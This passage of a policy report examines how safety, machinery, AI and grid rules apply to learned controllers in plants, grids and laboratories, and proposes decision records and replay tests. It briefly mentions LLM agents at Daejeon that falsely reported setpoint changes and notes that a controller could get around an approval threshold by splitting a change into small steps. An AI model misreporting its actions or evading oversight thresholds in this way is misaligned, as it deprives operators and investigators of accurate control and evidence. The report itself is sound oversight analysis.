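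Article 27 requires public bodies and some private companies to assess, before using a high-risk system, how it could affect people's fundamental rights, but it also excludes infrastructure. Such an assessment would add little to a hazard analysis of a distillation column, but it might have led a grid operator to ask which districts its controller tends to disconnect, and whether hospitals or poorer areas lose power more often.

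The third exception is partial. Providers of most systems in Annex III must register them in an EU database, much of which is public, but under Article 49 they register infrastructure systems only at national level. Security is a good reason not to publish a list of the AI systems that protect power grids. Without such a list, however, researchers and journalists can't find out how many learned systems the grids use, or check whether an accident involved one of the same type.

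### What the Machinery Regulation adds

The Machinery Regulation replaces a directive from 2006 and applies from 20 January 2027, so its own recording rules begin about 18 months before the AI requirements that the Commission still has to write. A machine must be able to identify the software it needs to operate safely and collect evidence of any change to that software, authorised or not. It must also support two kinds of record, which have longer retention periods than the AI Act's logs:

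| Record | Law | Minimum retention |
|---|---|---|
| Automatic event logs | AI Act | Six months |
| Provider's technical documentation | AI Act | Ten years after the system enters the market |
| Interventions and versions of safety software installed after sale | Machinery Regulation | Five years after each upload |
| Data on safety-related decisions by self-evolving systems | Machinery Regulation | One year after collection |

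An investigator could use the version record to find out which safety software was installed at the time of an accident. The decision data come closer to explaining an action than any record the AI Act specifies for infrastructure, though the Machinery Regulation doesn't list what they must contain. Both records are kept "exclusively" to show a national authority, on a reasoned request, that the machine meets the rules. Given that restriction, it is unclear whether an injured person could obtain them through a court.

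These rules also cover few optimisers. A distillation column does not count as a machine because it has no moving parts, but an air compressor does. The compressor policy that Bezold and colleagues trained only shares out the load, while other equipment protects the tanks from overpressure. The manufacturer would have to support a five-year record of changes to that equipment's software, but would not have to record any of the policy's decisions.

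## What do process-safety and grid rules already require?

A steam optimiser that falls outside the EU's AI and machinery laws may still control a column full of flammable liquid. Major-accident rules apply to that column whether a PID loop, an operator or a neural network sets the steam. Most of these rules are older than learned controllers. They require companies to identify the hazards at their sites, review changes and investigate accidents.

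### Chemical plants and refineries in the United States

The Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), the US workplace safety regulator, issued its process safety management standard in 1992. The current text, in eCFR's *Process safety management of highly hazardous chemicals*, does not mention AI. It covers processes that hold at least a threshold amount of a dangerous chemical, such as 1,500 pounds of chlorine or 10,000 pounds of flammable gas, and many refinery columns would qualify.

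The employer must first compile written information about the process, including safe upper and lower limits for variables such as temperature and pressure, and the consequences of exceeding them. The required information includes interlocks but not ordinary control logic. For the hypothetical column, the file would have to contain the pressure limit and the relief valve's design basis, but would not need to contain the policy's weights or reward.

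An advisory appendix comes closer to an explanation requirement, recommending that operating instructions for computerised control systems describe "the logic of the software" because operators may not otherwise understand it. An engineer can describe the logic of a PID loop in a few sentences, but for a learned policy could describe little more than its inputs, reward and limits.

A team must then carry out a hazard analysis, which includes considering what happens if the engineering controls fail. In a common method called HAZOP, the team looks for the causes and consequences of deviations such as "more steam". The team can list the AI controller as a possible cause of every deviation without knowing the controller's reasons. It must update the analysis at least every five years. A controller retrained monthly would go through 60 versions in that time, so the analysis stays valid only if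 the site also reviews the changes in between.

### Is retraining a change?

The management-of-change rules in the same standard require the employer to consider the technical basis of a change and its effect on safety before making it, and to train affected employees in the change before start-up. These rules do not apply to a "replacement in kind", defined as one that "satisfies the design specification".

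Installing an AI controller for the first time almost certainly counts as a change under process-safety rules. For AI agents that help with safety work, *5 AI Trends Defining the Future of Process Safety* (Shah, 2026) recommends that companies assess the hazards and consult workers before and after launch.

Whether a controller retrained on new data counts as a replacement in kind depends on the design specification, which the site or its vendor writes. Suppose the specification for the column's controller requires only that it read the same inputs, keep the steam setpoint between 8 and 12 tonnes per hour and pass a fixed set of simulator tests. The old version cuts steam to 9 tonnes per hour when the pressure reaches 5.6 bar, while the retrained one leaves it at 11. If both meet the specification, the site can argue that the new version is a replacement in kind, like a new valve of the same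 model. But a new valve of the same model closes much as the old one did, while two policies that pass the same tests may act very differently in a state nobody tested. If the specification identifies the exact weights, no retrained version can satisfy it.

The appendix lists "computer program revisions" among changes to equipment, which supports treating retraining as a change. Weights determine what the controller does, so a vendor could only weakly object that they are data. A better argument is that the appendix also lets operators vary conditions within established limits without a review, and a retrained policy that respects those limits arguably does nothing an operator couldn't do. However, retraining is more like bringing in a new operator than adjusting a valve, and the standard also requires new operators to be trained.

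**Changing the reward** is the clearest case. If engineers move the pressure penalty from 5.5 to 5.8 bar to save steam, the column will probably run at a higher pressure, even if the alarms and hard limits stay the same. Under the appendix, new operating conditions meant to improve yield or quality are a change in process technology. If the controller reads the product price as an input, a new price is different because the same policy is responding to new data.

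The duty falls on the employer even when a vendor makes the change. A vendor that updates a hosted model overnight could therefore put the site in breach before anyone there knows. The site needs a contract that guarantees notice of updates and preferably the right to refuse them. A security patch that doesn't change the controller's policy may well be a replacement in kind. The site can check this by running both versions on the same recorded inputs and comparing the outputs.

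If a controller learns continuously, a strict reading of the standard would require a review before every update, which is unworkable when the weights change hourly. The site could try to approve the learning procedure once, with limits on how far the policy may change, but the standard has no provision for approving a series of unknown changes in advance. It would be safer to train new versions separately and install them at intervals.

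A reviewer can learn a lot by running the old and new versions of a controller on last year's data. If the controller acts once a minute, that is 525,600 states. If the versions' steam setpoints differ by more than half a tonne in 0.4% of them, the reviewer has about 2,100 states to examine, and should worry more if most of these are at high pressure. This comparison would miss states that only the new version would cause.

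Even a thorough review doesn't record why the controller takes a particular action. The technical basis on the form might be "retrained on 2026 data to use 2% less steam", which only explains why the site installed the new version.

### What the site must do after an accident

The employer must investigate any incident that caused, or could reasonably have caused, a catastrophic release of a dangerous chemical. The fire at the column would qualify. It is less clear whether the duty covers a trip that shut off the steam in time.

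The investigation must start within 48 hours. The report must describe the incident and the factors that contributed to it, and the employer must keep it for five years. The eCFR text doesn't require the employer to keep the evidence behind the report, such as the controller's inputs and weights. A site that retrains its controller every night could replace it twice before the investigation starts. The site could then truthfully report that the controller had raised the steam while the pressure was climbing, even though it had already overwritten the version that did so.

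Employers also can't use trade secrecy to withhold information that investigators need to comply with the standard, though they can require a confidentiality agreement. This helps investigators if the site has the controller's weights, but much less if the weights are on the vendor's servers, because the duty is the employer's.

The employer must audit its own compliance at least every three years and keep the two latest reports. An auditor could compare the number of controller versions with the number of change reviews. A site with 36 versions and four reviews would have to show that the other 32 were replacements in kind.

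### EPA's changing rule

The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) has a parallel risk management rule, which is also meant to protect people and the environment outside the site. The rule's text on changes, reproduced in J. J. Keller's *Management of change* (2024), is nearly identical to OSHA's. Retraining therefore raises the same problem under both rules.

Other parts of the EPA rule keep changing. According to Sidley's *Environmental, Health, and Safety Update* (2026), EPA expanded the rule in 2017, rescinded or modified many of the new measures in 2019, and restored and expanded many of them in 2024. In February 2026 it proposed to revise the rule again. The proposal, *Accidental Release Prevention Requirements* (2026), includes changes to the provisions on third-party audits and employee participation. In an August summary, *EPA Proposes Significant Revisions to Risk Management Program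 Regulations* (2026), the law firm Spencer Fane describes the aim as closer alignment with OSHA's standard and expects a final rule later in the year.

The part of the 2024 rule most relevant to an opaque controller is the duty to analyse the root causes of a reportable accident, which applies from May 2027 unless EPA changes it first. EPA defines a root cause as a fundamental, system-related reason for the incident. The absence of blocked condensers from the training simulator would fit that definition if investigators could show that this was why the controller ignored the pressure. If they can't tell whether the simulator or the reward was responsible, they may name a cause that is easier to prove, such as the site's failure to clean the condenser. That would be a real cause, but the site could fix it without changing the controller.

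### Europe and Britain

The EU's Seveso III Directive covers sites with large quantities of dangerous substances. The site owner must take all measures necessary to prevent major accidents and be able to prove this to the authorities at any time. Owners of sites with the largest quantities must also write a safety report and review it at least every five years.

The Seveso directive's test for changes differs from OSHA's. The site owner must review its safety documents before any process change that could have significant consequences for major-accident hazards, so a loosely written design specification doesn't help the owner avoid a review. But the owner must judge beforehand whether a retrained policy could make a serious accident more likely, which is hard when the controller is opaque. After a major accident, the owner must report the circumstances to the authorities and update them if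 an investigation finds more. The directive does not specifically require a record of why a controller acted.

Britain kept its version of these rules after leaving the EU. The Health and Safety Executive (HSE), which helps enforce them, says that British safety law sets goals and so applies to any technology. A company must assess the risks of any AI that affects health and safety at work, and reduce them "so far as is reasonably practicable". In a prosecution under the Health and Safety at Work Act 1974, the company has to prove that it could not reasonably have done more. An unexplained action could therefore cause more difficulty for the company than for the prosecutor, whereas in an ordinary negligence claim it could cause more difficulty for a neighbour suing the company, because the neighbour has to prove fault.

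According to Whittaker's *Regulating AI*, a law firm's summary, an earlier HSE statement from 2024 treated "appropriate transparency and explainability" as a key principle. The current statement mentions neither. The legal duties are the same, since they come from legislation, but a site with an opaque controller now gets less guidance on how much explanation HSE expects. HSE plans to publish new guidance on AI in 2026/27. It has also studied AI in major-hazard process safety and is investigating whether relying on AI makes people in such industries perform worse. Safety+Health's *British agency report looks at AI in safety and health* describes an HSE review of about 250 AI uses, in which control of equipment and process plant was one of four main areas.

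### Power grids in North America

The North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC) writes mandatory standards for the high-voltage grid in the United States and much of Canada. Under its disturbance monitoring standard, PRC-002, the owners of selected equipment must record when circuit breakers open and close, the currents and voltages during faults, and slower swings in voltage and frequency. The clocks for the breaker and fault records must be accurate to within two milliseconds, which would have helped the investigators in Spain. But owners need to keep the data retrievable for only ten days, so anyone who needs it must request it quickly.

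If a learned controller opened a line to relieve an overload, the required data would show when the breaker opened and how the voltage responded. This standard does not require the owner to record the controller's inputs or whether the command came from the controller or an operator.

Two other NERC standards require owners to analyse automatic actions. One, PRC-004, covers protection systems, which disconnect faulty equipment. If a protection system operates wrongly, the owner must investigate until it finds the cause or declares that it can't. So an owner can comply without ever explaining the action, even for conventional relays. A controller that switches lines to relieve overloads probably doesn't count as a protection system under PRC-004.

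An AI controller on the grid might count as a remedial action scheme under PRC-012. These schemes detect predetermined conditions on the grid and respond automatically, for example by disconnecting generators or rearranging lines. The owner has to help analyse each operation, including whether the scheme responded as designed. That is easy to check for a written rule such as "if line A trips, disconnect generator B". A learned policy's design consists of a reward and a training procedure, so it is hard to say what a response "as designed" would be. PRC-012 also requires a new review when the owner changes a scheme's logic, except to correct errors, so most retraining would probably need one. However, an owner could argue that a policy that responds to whatever state it observes doesn't detect "predetermined" conditions, and so isn't a remedial action scheme.

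Utilities must also report major events under another standard, EOP-004. NERC (2026) put a revised version to its board for adoption in June. NERC also runs a more detailed event analysis programme, but participation is voluntary.

**Software changes on the grid.** NERC's cyber security standard *CIP-010-5* requires utilities to authorise and document software changes that may alter their security controls. The federal energy regulator approved it in March 2026 as part of a package of 11 revised standards, according to the Federal Register (2026). The previous version requires utilities to compare changes with a baseline of operating systems, firmware, installed software, open network ports and security patches, as Public Utilities Fortnightly's *A Tale of Two Baselines* explains.

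Ampyx Cyber's *AI Change Management for Utilities* warns that a vendor's model update can change an AI tool's behaviour without affecting this baseline. Ampyx sells advice on the subject, but the list supports its argument, since a file of new weights can leave every version number unchanged unless the utility counts the weights as software. Because the standard is about security, a utility could also comply fully without ever testing whether the tool switches lines sensibly with the new weights.

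A NERC white paper on real-time operations discusses machine learning in control rooms, but NERC's white papers are not binding. According to a commentary on Energy Central, NERC's cyber security standards contain nothing for or against AI because nearly all of them predate generative AI.

On 17 September 2026, New York's Public Service Commission took up an order requiring utilities to report on their AI operations twice a year, according to The News International's *New York now requires utilities to report their AI use* (2026). King's *New York to begin monitoring utilities' use of AI* (2026) gives facility inspections, outage modelling and customer service as typical uses, none of which directly controls the grid. Twice-yearly reports could help regulators find out which utilities use learned controllers, but they are unlikely to explain a controller's individual actions.

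### Laboratories

OSHA's process safety standard rarely applies to laboratories, because few hold as much as 100 pounds of phosgene or 10,000 pounds of flammable gas. A separate OSHA standard, 29 CFR 1910.1450, requires laboratories that use hazardous chemicals to have a written chemical hygiene plan. The plan must state which activities need approval in advance, but the employer chooses them. Employers must keep records of any exposure measurements and medical examinations, but not of each experiment. US employers also have a general duty to protect workers from recognised hazards that could kill or seriously injure them.

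Committees fill some of the gaps in the rules. Institutions that receive federal health-research funding for work with recombinant DNA must have a biosafety committee, which reviews many of the experiments. No comparable federal rule requires a committee to review chemical reactions, although many universities have such a committee.

Safety limits in laboratories can be informal. In 2010, two students at Texas Tech University made about 10 grams of an explosive compound, which detonated, and one of them lost three fingers. The US Chemical Safety Board found that their supervisors had set a limit of 100 milligrams only by word of mouth. A laboratory robot could enforce such a limit more reliably than people do, but only if someone writes it into the software.

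An AI that chooses the experiments is much harder to review. Fifty reagents allow 1,225 possible pairs and 19,600 possible sets of three, even before counting different amounts, temperatures or orders of mixing. A supervisor can't approve each of these individually, and might instead approve every reagent on the shelf with a cap on volume. Under that general approval, the AI could choose a dangerous mixture that the supervisor never considered. If the mixture exploded, investigators might have a complete record of what the robot dispensed, but only if the laboratory or its vendor had chosen to keep one.

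Automated pilot plants can fall outside both OSHA standards. The laboratory standard doesn't cover work that simulates a production process, and a small pilot plant may hold too little material for the process safety standard to apply. The general duty would then be the main legal protection against an explosion.

None of the main duties expressly requires a site to record why a controller acted:

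| Sector | Duty | Record required | Must it include the controller's reason? |
|---|---|---|---|
| US chemical plants and refineries | Review changes before making them | Technical basis, safety effects and authorisation | No, only the reason for the change |
| US chemical plants and refineries | Investigate serious incidents and near misses | Report with contributing factors, kept for five years | Not expressly |
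| Major-hazard sites in the EU | Prove that all necessary measures are in place | Safety report at the largest sites | No |
| Workplaces in Britain | Assess risks and reduce them as far as reasonably practicable | Risk assessment, in writing for all but the smallest employers | No |
| North American grid | Monitor disturbances | Breaker positions and electrical measurements, retrievable for ten days | No |
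| North American grid | Analyse remedial action schemes | Findings on whether the scheme responded as designed | Not expressly |
| US laboratories | Plan for chemical hazards | Chemical hygiene plan, exposure and medical records | No |

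## What records and explanations have been proposed?

Because existing safety rules rarely call for a record of why a controller acted, security agencies, standards bodies and researchers have proposed requirements of their own. Some demand a record of what happened, some an explanation of why, and some disclosure of how the system was built. For the hypothetical distillation column, each would have given investigators something different:

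| Demand | What it might have shown | What it would have left open |
|---|---|---|
| Record | The controller's version, its readings and the steam setpoint of 11.2 | Why the controller barely reacted to pressure |
| Explanation | That the bottom temperature and the product price drove the increase | Whether the explanation was faithful |
| Disclosure | That the reward penalised pressure only above 5.5 bar and the simulator had no blocked condensers | Whether either mattered at 03:10 |

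The record matters most, because investigators need it to test an explanation or to find out whether a flaw in the training had any effect.

### Guidance from nine security agencies

On 3 December 2025, CISA and eight partner agencies, together representing seven countries, published the fullest proposal for plants and grids. Their guide covers cyberattacks as well as accidents, and much of its advice would help an accident investigator.

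They advise site owners to list every AI component, and everything that relies on one, and to log the inputs and outputs of each. The logs should identify the AI separately from any user or ordinary machine account. Otherwise, if an AI enters setpoints through an operator's login, it will look to an investigator as if the operator made the changes.

The agencies' example of an audit trail contains timestamps, inputs and outputs, but it is for a maintenance tool that can only read plant data. To replay a controller's actions, investigators also need the version that was running and its memory. The agencies recommend updating models continuously with new plant data, but don't expressly tell owners to keep the versions they replace. A site that followed this advice could have complete input logs but no copy of the version needed to replay them.

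Owners should require vendors to supply a software bill of materials, which lists a product's components, and to say where any AI model is hosted. The list's minimum contents are the same for AI as for other software, so it might identify a neural-network library without revealing anything about the reward or the training data.

The agencies also want vendors to tell customers about any sign that the AI can give improper advice or take inappropriate action. These warnings could prevent accidents that a site's own records would not. If the column's vendor had seen the same controller ignore pressure at another plant and had warned the site owner, the owner could have tightened the limits before 03:10.

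**Human intervention.** The agencies advise owners to limit AI control without a human in the loop, because problems can escalate before operators notice them. Where an AI changes control logic, owners can bring in a person when a safety threshold, a second sensor or a change in the plant's state triggers it. The column's operator can't approve 720 actions in a shift, but could approve every steam increase above 0.5 tonnes per hour. The increase of 1.2 tonnes per hour at 03:10 would then have needed approval, and the site could have asked the operator to enter a reason. The rule would have to cover the total change over several minutes, or the controller could make the same increase without approval in three steps of 0.4.

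The agencies are firmest about large language models, which they say "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions" in OT because they can produce plausible falsehoods. The false reports from the agents at Daejeon support this advice. The advice doesn't rule out an LLM agent that changes setpoints within fixed limits, although such an agent can still affect safety.

The agencies are much more tentative about explanations. They suggest that owners explore readable models and explanation tools where possible, but concede that these tools may not be adequate for OT. Their caution seems fair, because few experiments have tested explanations on industrial controllers. All of the guidance is voluntary.

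### A flight recorder for robots

Winfield and Jirotka (2017), in *The case for an ethical black box*, proposed that robots and autonomous systems should carry the equivalent of an aircraft's flight data recorder to continuously store sensor readings and internal status. *Towards Moral Autonomous Systems* (2017) claims that such a recorder would let an investigator discover "exactly why" a robot had made a wrong decision. The robot it describes has a separate module for ethical reasoning, and the recorder would store that module's successive states. The claim is plausible if an engineer can read those states. The compressor network's states would be hundreds of unlabelled numbers, which would help investigators replay its actions but would not explain why it took them.

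*An Ethical Black Box for Social Robots* (Winfield, van Maris and colleagues, 2022) turns the idea into a draft standard for robots that interact with people. Data flow only from the robot to the recorder, so that the recorder cannot interfere with the robot. The recorder stores both its own time and the robot's, which would expose any difference between their clocks. When the memory is full, new entries overwrite the oldest.

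The draft requires the recorder to hold the name and contact details of a person responsible for the robot, which helps with accountability. The robot's version number, sensor readings, motor commands and the field for a decision and its reason are all optional, so a recorder could comply while storing little more than the time. Optional fields make sense for robots with very different equipment, but for a learned controller the version and the inputs would have to be compulsory.

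Researchers from the same project have tested the recorder in staged accidents. *A Simulated real-world upper-body Exoskeleton Accident and Investigation* (Winfield, Webb and colleagues, 2024) describes one that volunteers acted out in February 2024. A warehouse worker wearing a powered exoskeleton had a scuffle with a colleague, who fell. Later the worker was lifting boxes alone when one fell and hit the worker in the face. Two investigators who had not seen the events interviewed the participants and examined the recorder's data, which consisted of 12 values a second.

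In the second accident, every value in the data had dropped to zero. The investigators correctly concluded that the exoskeleton had lost power, which had been cut as part of the plan. They could not determine whether the worker had pushed the colleague. The data showed no arm movement during the scuffle, but the investigators had little confidence in this evidence because a fault had kept the muscle-sensor readings out of the recorder.

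Winfield and colleagues call the zeros unambiguous evidence of a power loss, but they also report that zeros could mean the recorder itself had failed. They recommend adding a "heartbeat", a regular entry confirming that the robot is switched on and working.

The investigators found the sensor data hard to understand and wanted software that could plot or replay them. In hindsight, they would have looked at the data before the interviews to ask better questions. They also warned that logs can be persuasive and misleading, because they record only part of what happened.

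The trial is useful evidence about what goes wrong with recorders in practice. But it had no comparison team working without the data, and the cause was a power cut, so it can't show whether a recorder would help explain a neural network's decision.

### Standards for transparency and logging

IEEE, an association of engineers, has tried to make transparency measurable. Its standard 7001-2021 sets out five levels of transparency, from minimally acceptable to stringent, for each group with an interest in an autonomous system, as IEEE's *How To Make Autonomous Systems More Transparent and Trustworthy* explains. In the standard, "transparency" includes both records and explanations. Users need a simple way to understand what the system is doing and why, while investigators need to trace the internal processes that may have led to an accident.

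A buyer could specify a level in a contract, and an assessor could grade an existing system. Separate scales are useful because a system can serve one group well and another badly. For example, an LLM agent that answers operators' questions fluently but keeps no log might score well for users and poorly for investigators.

A forthcoming international standard, ISO/IEC 24970, deals only with logging. It had reached its final draft by June 2026, according to *Two standards, one architecture* (Smith, 2026). A European companion, EN 18229-1, was at an earlier stage and is meant to link the technical details to the AI Act's logging duties.

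In the 2025 draft of ISO/IEC 24970, a log entry can include a timestamp, the source, the type of event, the data and a severity level. The technical documentation must justify the choice of events to log and the accuracy of the timestamps, and specify what happens when the log's memory fills up. The draft also defines a transfer of control as one controller, human or automatic, taking over from another. Logging these transfers would help resolve a dispute between an operator and a vendor about who was in charge when, for example, the pressure in a plant rose.

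The draft leaves the choice of which events to log to a risk assessment, which could be a problem for plants. Apart from user requests and human intervention, most of its triggers for logging are signs of trouble, such as software errors, unusual inputs, attacks and drift. At 03:10 the column's controller received a plausible reading and sent a setpoint within its limits, so these triggers might not have produced a log entry. According to the draft's introduction, developers can't fully know what is important to log until the system is running. That is a good reason for a plant to log every action, which the draft allows.

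VDE's *EU AI Act* (2025), a summary from a German engineering association, adds that under the draft, sites should store logs long term only if laws or regulations require it. A site that followed this could delete evidence of slow damage, such as records of the temperature swings that cracked the pipe in the earlier example.

Other standards cover disclosure and explanation in general. ISO/IEC's *Transparency taxonomy of AI systems* (2025) organises the information people may need about a system. ISO/IEC TS 6254, which Connected Automated Driving's *Standards List* dates to September 2025, describes the aims and methods of explaining machine-learning models.

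*As AI makes decisions for factories, who keeps it in check?* (2026), a report from the Chinese state broadcaster CGTN, covers a forum at an industrial conference in Beijing on 1–3 December 2026 that focused partly on reliability testing of industrial AI agents. Published test results would help an auditor judge a version of an agent before a site installs it. After an accident, investigators would still need the record of what that version did.

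### Journals for AI agents

LLM agents need more elaborate logs because they use other software, pass tasks to one another and write out their reasons. *A Three-Pillar Governance Framework for Safe and Trustworthy AI Agents* (Cheng, Cheng and Siu, 2026) proposes a "decision journal" for each agent. It would record the context, the sources of the inputs, the rules that applied, the agent's written reasoning, the resulting action and any human approval or override. An activity journal would record each tool the agent used and each change in its state.

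Their example, an illustration rather than a test, is an agent that answers customers' emails. In the sample log, a rule requires human approval once the agent has drafted an email. An LLM decides that this condition is met and gives the reason that the progress records show an email generated at 08:24:37. A reader can check that reason against the other entries.

A plant's journal would need the same kind of check, because the Daejeon agents reported setpoint changes that never happened. The site should log commands at the equipment that receives them and store the agent's text separately, as an unverified claim. It should keep the agent's thinking as well as its final answer.

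Kurtz and Krawiecka argue in *Who Governs the Machine?* (2026) that every agent needs its own identity. When one agent passes a task and its access rights to another, the organisation may never have decided who answers for the result. They write about office computing, but the problem also applies to a plant like Fadhili, where several agents control one unit. If the log there attributed a setpoint change only to "AI", an investigator could not tell which agent had made it.

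### A minimum decision record

None of these proposals specifies everything that investigators of the column would need, but a site could combine them into one decision record. Here is what it might contain for the hypothetical action at 03:10:

| Field | Entry at 03:10 | Question it answers |
|---|---|---|
| Time, on the historian's clock and the controller's | 03:10:00 on both | What happened first? |
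| Identity | Column optimiser, acting on its own | Who or what made the change? |
| Version | Fingerprint of the weights, software and limits | Which controller should investigators rerun? |
| Inputs as the controller used them | Bottom temperature 118 °C, signal good; 499 others | What did it act on, and was any of it wrong? |
| Memory and random seed | 128 stored numbers; no random draws | Can a replay repeat the action exactly? |
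| Requested action | Steam 11.2, reflux 46 | What did the controller choose? |
| Action after limits | Unchanged | Did another system alter the choice? |
| Plant's response | Steam flow 11.1 at 03:11 | Did the equipment obey? |
| Mode and human intervention | Automatic; no approval or override | Was a person involved? |
| Explanation shown | None | What did the operator have to go on? |
| Heartbeat and checksum | Both normal | Is the record complete and undamaged? |

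The fingerprint is a short code that a program calculates from a file. Changing a single weight changes the code, so investigators can check that they have the right version without relying on its file name. Because the inputs and memory are stored at every step, investigators can start a replay at 03:10.

The site or its vendor also has to keep one set of records for each version of the controller, including the weights, the reward, the training settings, the simulator and the test results. Investigators would need these for any retraining tests, and they would also need the name of a person responsible for that version.

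The record preserves what investigators need to test possible reasons for the controller's actions. It has no field for the true reason because no known method can reliably determine it.

### What the record would cost

Suppose a controller reads 500 inputs once a second, and the site stores each as an 8-byte number:

500 × 8 × 86,400 = 345,600,000 bytes a day

That is about 346 MB a day, or 126 GB a year before compression. A one-terabyte drive would hold nearly eight years of data. A controller that acts once a minute, like the one on the column, would need only about 2 GB a year for the same inputs. Many historians do not preserve every value when they compress data, so the site should use compression that does.

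Old versions of a small network take up very little space. At 4 bytes each, 17,500 weights come to 70 KB, so a site that retrained every night would add about 26 MB a year. An LLM with 100 billion weights takes up about 200 GB at 2 bytes each, and a site that replaced it monthly would need 2.4 TB a year. Video can also take up a lot of space. One laboratory camera recording at 5 megabits a second produces 54 GB a day, more than 150 times as much as the 500 inputs.

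For most plant controllers, engineers' time would probably cost more than storage. Engineers would have to capture the inputs after any filtering, synchronise the clocks and check regularly that replay works. In an older control system, the vendor might have to change the software first. The draft ISO/IEC 24970 also warns that logging can slow an AI system down. A separate recorder that only receives copies of the data would reduce that problem.

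### Objections to keeping the records

A complete decision record would be useful to an attacker. CISA and its partners warn that collecting operational data in one place can help attackers plan more targeted damage. An attacker who also had the weights could test false readings on a copy of the controller until some set made it overheat the column.

The agencies recommend sending data out of the control network in one direction only, so that an attacker can't use the archive as a way into the plant. An attacker could still steal the archive. The site could encrypt it and store the weights separately from the inputs, but some extra risk would remain. For most process data the extra risk may be modest, since the historian already holds much of the same information.

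**Trade secrets** concern vendors because the weights are a large part of what they sell, and a competitor could train an imitation on enough recorded inputs and outputs. Owners have secrets too, since their process data can reveal how they run the plant. A vendor could keep the weights and give the site only the fingerprint. After an accident, the vendor would produce the weights and investigators would check that they matched the fingerprint. This protects the vendor's secret, but it fails if the vendor has deleted the weights or gone out of business.

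Investigators don't need to read all the recorded data, because they can extract the hours around an accident and use software to plot and replay them. Critics may also object to the volume, since five hundred inputs a second amount to 43 million readings a day and the exoskeleton investigators struggled with 12 values a second. A more serious risk is that nobody checks the recorder until it is needed. The exoskeleton's recorder was missing its muscle-sensor data on the day of the staged accident, and a plant could run for months with a similar gap. Replaying a few randomly chosen actions each month would probably expose it.

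Stored explanations can create false confidence, because a SHAP chart or an agent's written explanation in an official log may look as reliable as the temperature reading beside it, even if it misstates why the controller acted. But without these explanations, investigators would not know what the operator had seen. An operator who read on the screen that the controller had raised the steam because the product price was good may have had no reason to suspect the thermometer. The site should therefore keep the explanation, labelled with the method that produced it, because it is evidence about the operator's decision even if it is wrong about the controller's.

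## How could the requirements be enforced?

Most sites that keep complete decision records today do so by choice. If a rule made these records compulsory, somebody would still have to check them during normal operation and secure them quickly after an accident. Regulators, investigators, insurers and customers each have some of the powers needed to do this, but for some sites nobody has them.

### Before the controller takes over

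An authority has the most leverage before start-up, because the site owner wants to run the controller and every week of delay costs money. Under the Seveso directive, EU countries must stop a site from operating if its measures against major accidents are seriously deficient. Their authorities also examine the safety reports of the largest sites, and could ask how the owner would reconstruct an AI controller's actions. But if the plant's other safeguards are sound, a poor log is unlikely to count as a serious deficiency. In the United States, OSHA's process safety standard doesn't require a permit. The employer carries out its own review before start-up, so an official may not see the controller before it runs.

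The AI Act's conformity assessment is also weaker for infrastructure than it sounds. Under the European Commission's text of *Article 43*, the provider of a high-risk system for gas or electricity supply assesses its own product, without an outside body. A substantial modification requires a new assessment, but planned changes don't count as substantial modifications. The provider of a controller that keeps learning could therefore try to cover years of retraining with a broad sentence about adapting to new plant data. The Commission can make outside assessment compulsory without a new law, but must first consider how well self-assessment works.

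### The replay test

A permit or contract could instead require the site to pass a replay test. An auditor picks past moments at random, and the site has to reproduce the controller's action at each one from its own records. The auditor then compares each result with the setpoint the control system stored separately. Different processors round numbers slightly differently, so the two sides should agree on a margin beforehand, such as 0.01 tonnes of steam per hour.

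If the site can't reproduce a fraction q of its actions, a random sample of n actions will include at least one failure with probability

1 − (1 − q)ⁿ

Checking ten random actions would expose a 10% gap only 65% of the time, while checking 59 would expose a 5% gap 95% of the time. But gaps tend to cluster. If the site lost one version that ran for a single week, a random sample of 59 actions from the year would miss that week about a third of the time. The auditor should therefore also check at least one action from every version on the site's list and a few from just after restarts, when the controller's memory is most likely to cause trouble.

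Passing the test could also be a condition for letting a controller act on its own. At Yokkaichi, operators spent six months typing in the AI's proposals before it moved the valves itself. A permit could keep a controller at that advisory stage until the site has replayed 59 randomly chosen proposals without a failure.

Passing a replay test shows only that the records are complete, so a controller that ignores pressure would pass as easily as a good one. The test is also harder to run on an LLM agent, because the auditor would have to repeat each run and compare the spread of answers. No regulator appears to require a replay test yet.

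### While the plant is running

Seveso authorities normally visit the largest sites every year, unless their inspection programme sets another interval. OSHA can inspect American plants and fine employers, but its maximum fine for a wilful or repeated violation was $165,514 in 2025, which is small compared with the cost of a day's lost production at a refinery. Neither set of rules requires decision records, so an inspector who found none would have to find another breach before taking action.

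For high-risk AI systems, the European Commission's text of *Article 74* gives national authorities full access to the provider's documentation and to its training, validation and test data, remotely if appropriate. The authorities can demand the source code only if they need it to assess compliance and have exhausted other checks or found them insufficient.

For a learned controller, the source code may matter less than these conditions suggest. The program that runs a network like the compressor policy can be a few hundred lines long and much the same for every customer. The weights differ, and the Act doesn't say whether they count as source code. Authorities may find an older power more useful. The EU's general product-surveillance law lets them obtain a sample of a product and reverse-engineer it, and Article 74 lets them do this remotely for AI. They could use that power to feed altered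 inputs to a copy of the controller and see what it does.

Inspectors should also test the recorder. They could ask the site to disconnect one of the recorder's inputs for ten minutes and see whether an alarm goes off. Such a test would have revealed the exoskeleton's missing muscle readings.

artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Chapter XII* sets the maximum fine for a provider or site owner that breaches its main duties at €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. For small and medium-sized companies, the maximum is the lower of the two. A vendor with €20 million in turnover could therefore be fined up to €600,000, and a group with €20 billion up to €600 million.

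The fine for giving an authority misleading information is smaller, at most €7.5 million or 1%. Suppose a large company has lost its logs and expects the maximum 3% fine if it admits this. If being caught in a lie would add only 1%, the company would pay less on average by lying whenever the chance of being caught is below 75%. In practice, authorities must take cooperation into account when they set a fine, which makes honesty more attractive than in this example. Authorities would still do better to rely on records that are hard to falsify.

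### Who has to report an accident?

An investigator can't secure evidence without knowing that there has been an accident. The main reporting rules differ in how fast they work and whether they cover a controller that fails without an attacker:

| Rule | Trigger | Deadline | Attacker needed? |
|---|---|---|---|
| US Chemical Safety Board | Release causing death, hospital admission or at least $1 million of damage | 8 hours | No |
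| US cyber-incident law of 2022 | Substantial cyber incident at a covered company | 72 hours | Yes |
| EU AI Act | Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days | No |
| EU AI Act | Death | 10 days | No |
| EU AI Act | Serious harm to health, property or the environment | 15 days | No |

The American cyber law leaves the details to a CISA rule, but its definition of an incident covers only events that occur "without lawful authority". A controller that overheats a column on its own is acting with the site's authority, so the site would have to report the event only if it reasonably believed that an intruder had, for example, falsified the thermometer reading. The EU's cybersecurity directive, NIS2, doesn't require an attacker, and it covers refineries and many chemical manufacturers. A serious disruption caused by faulty control software could fall under it, with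 a first warning due within 24 hours.

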